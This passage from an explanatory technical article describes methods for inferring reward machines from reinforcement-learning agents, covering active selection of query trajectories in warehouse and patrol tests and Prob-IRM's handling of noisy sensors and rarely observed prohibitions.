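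4. Ask for the agent's action probabilities after the 250 pairs with the highest scores. Wherever the probabilities differ, add the pair as a constraint and solve again.
5. Move on to trajectories one step longer, until the remaining candidates differ only in the names of their states and events.

Only a difference in behaviour eliminates candidates. If the agent acts the same way after both trajectories, they may still lead to different machine states, as success and failure did in the block example.

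Comparing a trajectory that trips the alarm with one that doesn't would separate the candidates that ignore the alarm from those that treat it as fatal. Nobody has to trip the alarm if the agent (or whoever controls it) can report what it would do afterwards, but recorded behaviour can settle the question only if someone has tripped it.

One of the two tests included a prohibition. In a 16-cell warehouse, a robot had to go back and forth between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding a four-cell danger zone. Given all trajectories of up to 9 steps, the solver recovered the task and gave the danger zone its own label. The active method started with trajectories of up to 3 steps, which left more than 150,000 candidates. Shehab and colleagues kept 10,000 of them. With samples of 100 candidates, the method found the true machine in all 15 trials by length 12, but with samples of 50 it needed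 lengths of up to 18. Asking about random pairs eliminated almost no candidates by length 20.

The other test was the patrol of four rooms, again with hidden labels. The table compares the active method with one that uses every trajectory.

| | Every trajectory | Chosen trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum length | 9 | 13 |
| Trajectories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Constraints | 414 million | 292,000 |
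| Memory for the constraints | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

With samples of 200 candidates, 96.6 per cent of 30 trials reached the true machine by length 13, compared with 83.3 per cent with samples of 100. Random questions still left 378 candidates on average.

These problems are small, and the method assumes that the observer can obtain exact action probabilities for any trajectory it chooses. But the results show that a modest number of well-chosen questions can replace a very large amount of indiscriminately collected data. This matters especially for prohibitions, because ordinary data seldom contains the histories that would reveal them.

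### Noisy events and well-worn paths

JIRP and the 2025 method of Shehab and colleagues both assume that the learner reads events correctly. Parac and colleagues drop that assumption. In their office grid, when a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time detects a coffee machine, the agent can be only about 65 per cent sure that it is at one, because 2 of the 108 cells have one. A single contradictory trace may mean that the learned automaton is wrong or that a sensor misfired, so JIRP's test no longer works.

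Prob-IRM keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine. When an attempt ends, it checks how much probability the machine assigned to the actual outcome (success, dead end or unfinished). It learns a new machine if the average error since it last learned one passes a threshold. The chosen threshold corresponds roughly to assigning less than 55 per cent to the right outcome. The new machine replaces the old one only if it scores better on the examples.

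Prob-IRM also drops the usual search for the fewest states, in which the learner adds a state only when no smaller machine fits. With noisy data, the learner may leave some examples unexplained for a penalty, and such a search would stop too early because it could treat awkward examples as noise instead of adding a state. Prob-IRM therefore allows the learner up to 10 states from the start. I think stopping too early is a hazard for any learner that prefers few states and tolerates errors, since it would be penalized least for ignoring rare examples, and violations are often rare.

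The same paper warns about a problem that interaction itself creates. Once an agent follows a learned machine, its traces "concentrate on near-optimal paths". It may collect successes along one route and no dead ends at all, and a learner that discounts infrequent examples can then forget a prohibition it had already learned. Parac and colleagues take two precautions:

- They weight each example by the inverse of how common its outcome is. With 500 successes and 5 dead ends, each dead end counts 100 times as much as a success.
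- They generate extra examples from the current machine. The program lists every path from the start to success or failure, takes all subsequences of each path and labels them with the machine's own verdict. These examples get a quarter of the weight of observed ones.

For a machine that has the alarm rule, the paths in the key-door-alarm task are kd, x and kx. Their subsequences give five examples (k, d, kd, x and kx), and the two with an alarm are dead ends. The rule therefore stays in the data after the agent stops tripping the alarm. If the machine ignores the alarm, its only path is kd, so none of the generated examples contains an alarm and they can't supply a prohibition that the learner has never found.

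In the office grid, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a correct handmade machine on the coffee task and on one that added mail, at sensor confidences of 100, 90 and 80 per cent. On the hardest of the three tasks, visiting four places in order, it fell behind at 80 per cent, which Parac and colleagues attribute to one difficult set of maps. A learner that treated every sensor reading as correct did well without noise but much worse with it. At 80 per cent confidence, Prob-IRM's performance held up with three places to visit, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five, because successful runs without a sensor error become exponentially rarer as the runs get longer.

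In one coffee experiment with noise on all the relevant sensors, the learned machine did better than the handmade one. False detections of coffee and office together can push the handmade machine towards "task complete" before the agent has done anything, which ends the attempt. The learned machine required more evidence of success, so it was slower to reach "task complete". The correct task was in effect too permissive for unreliable sensors.

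The experiments report rewards per attempt. A dead end lowers the reward by 1, so high rewards suggest that the agent was avoiding the decorations. They don't show whether the learned machine contained a rule to avoid them or the agent's route never went near them.
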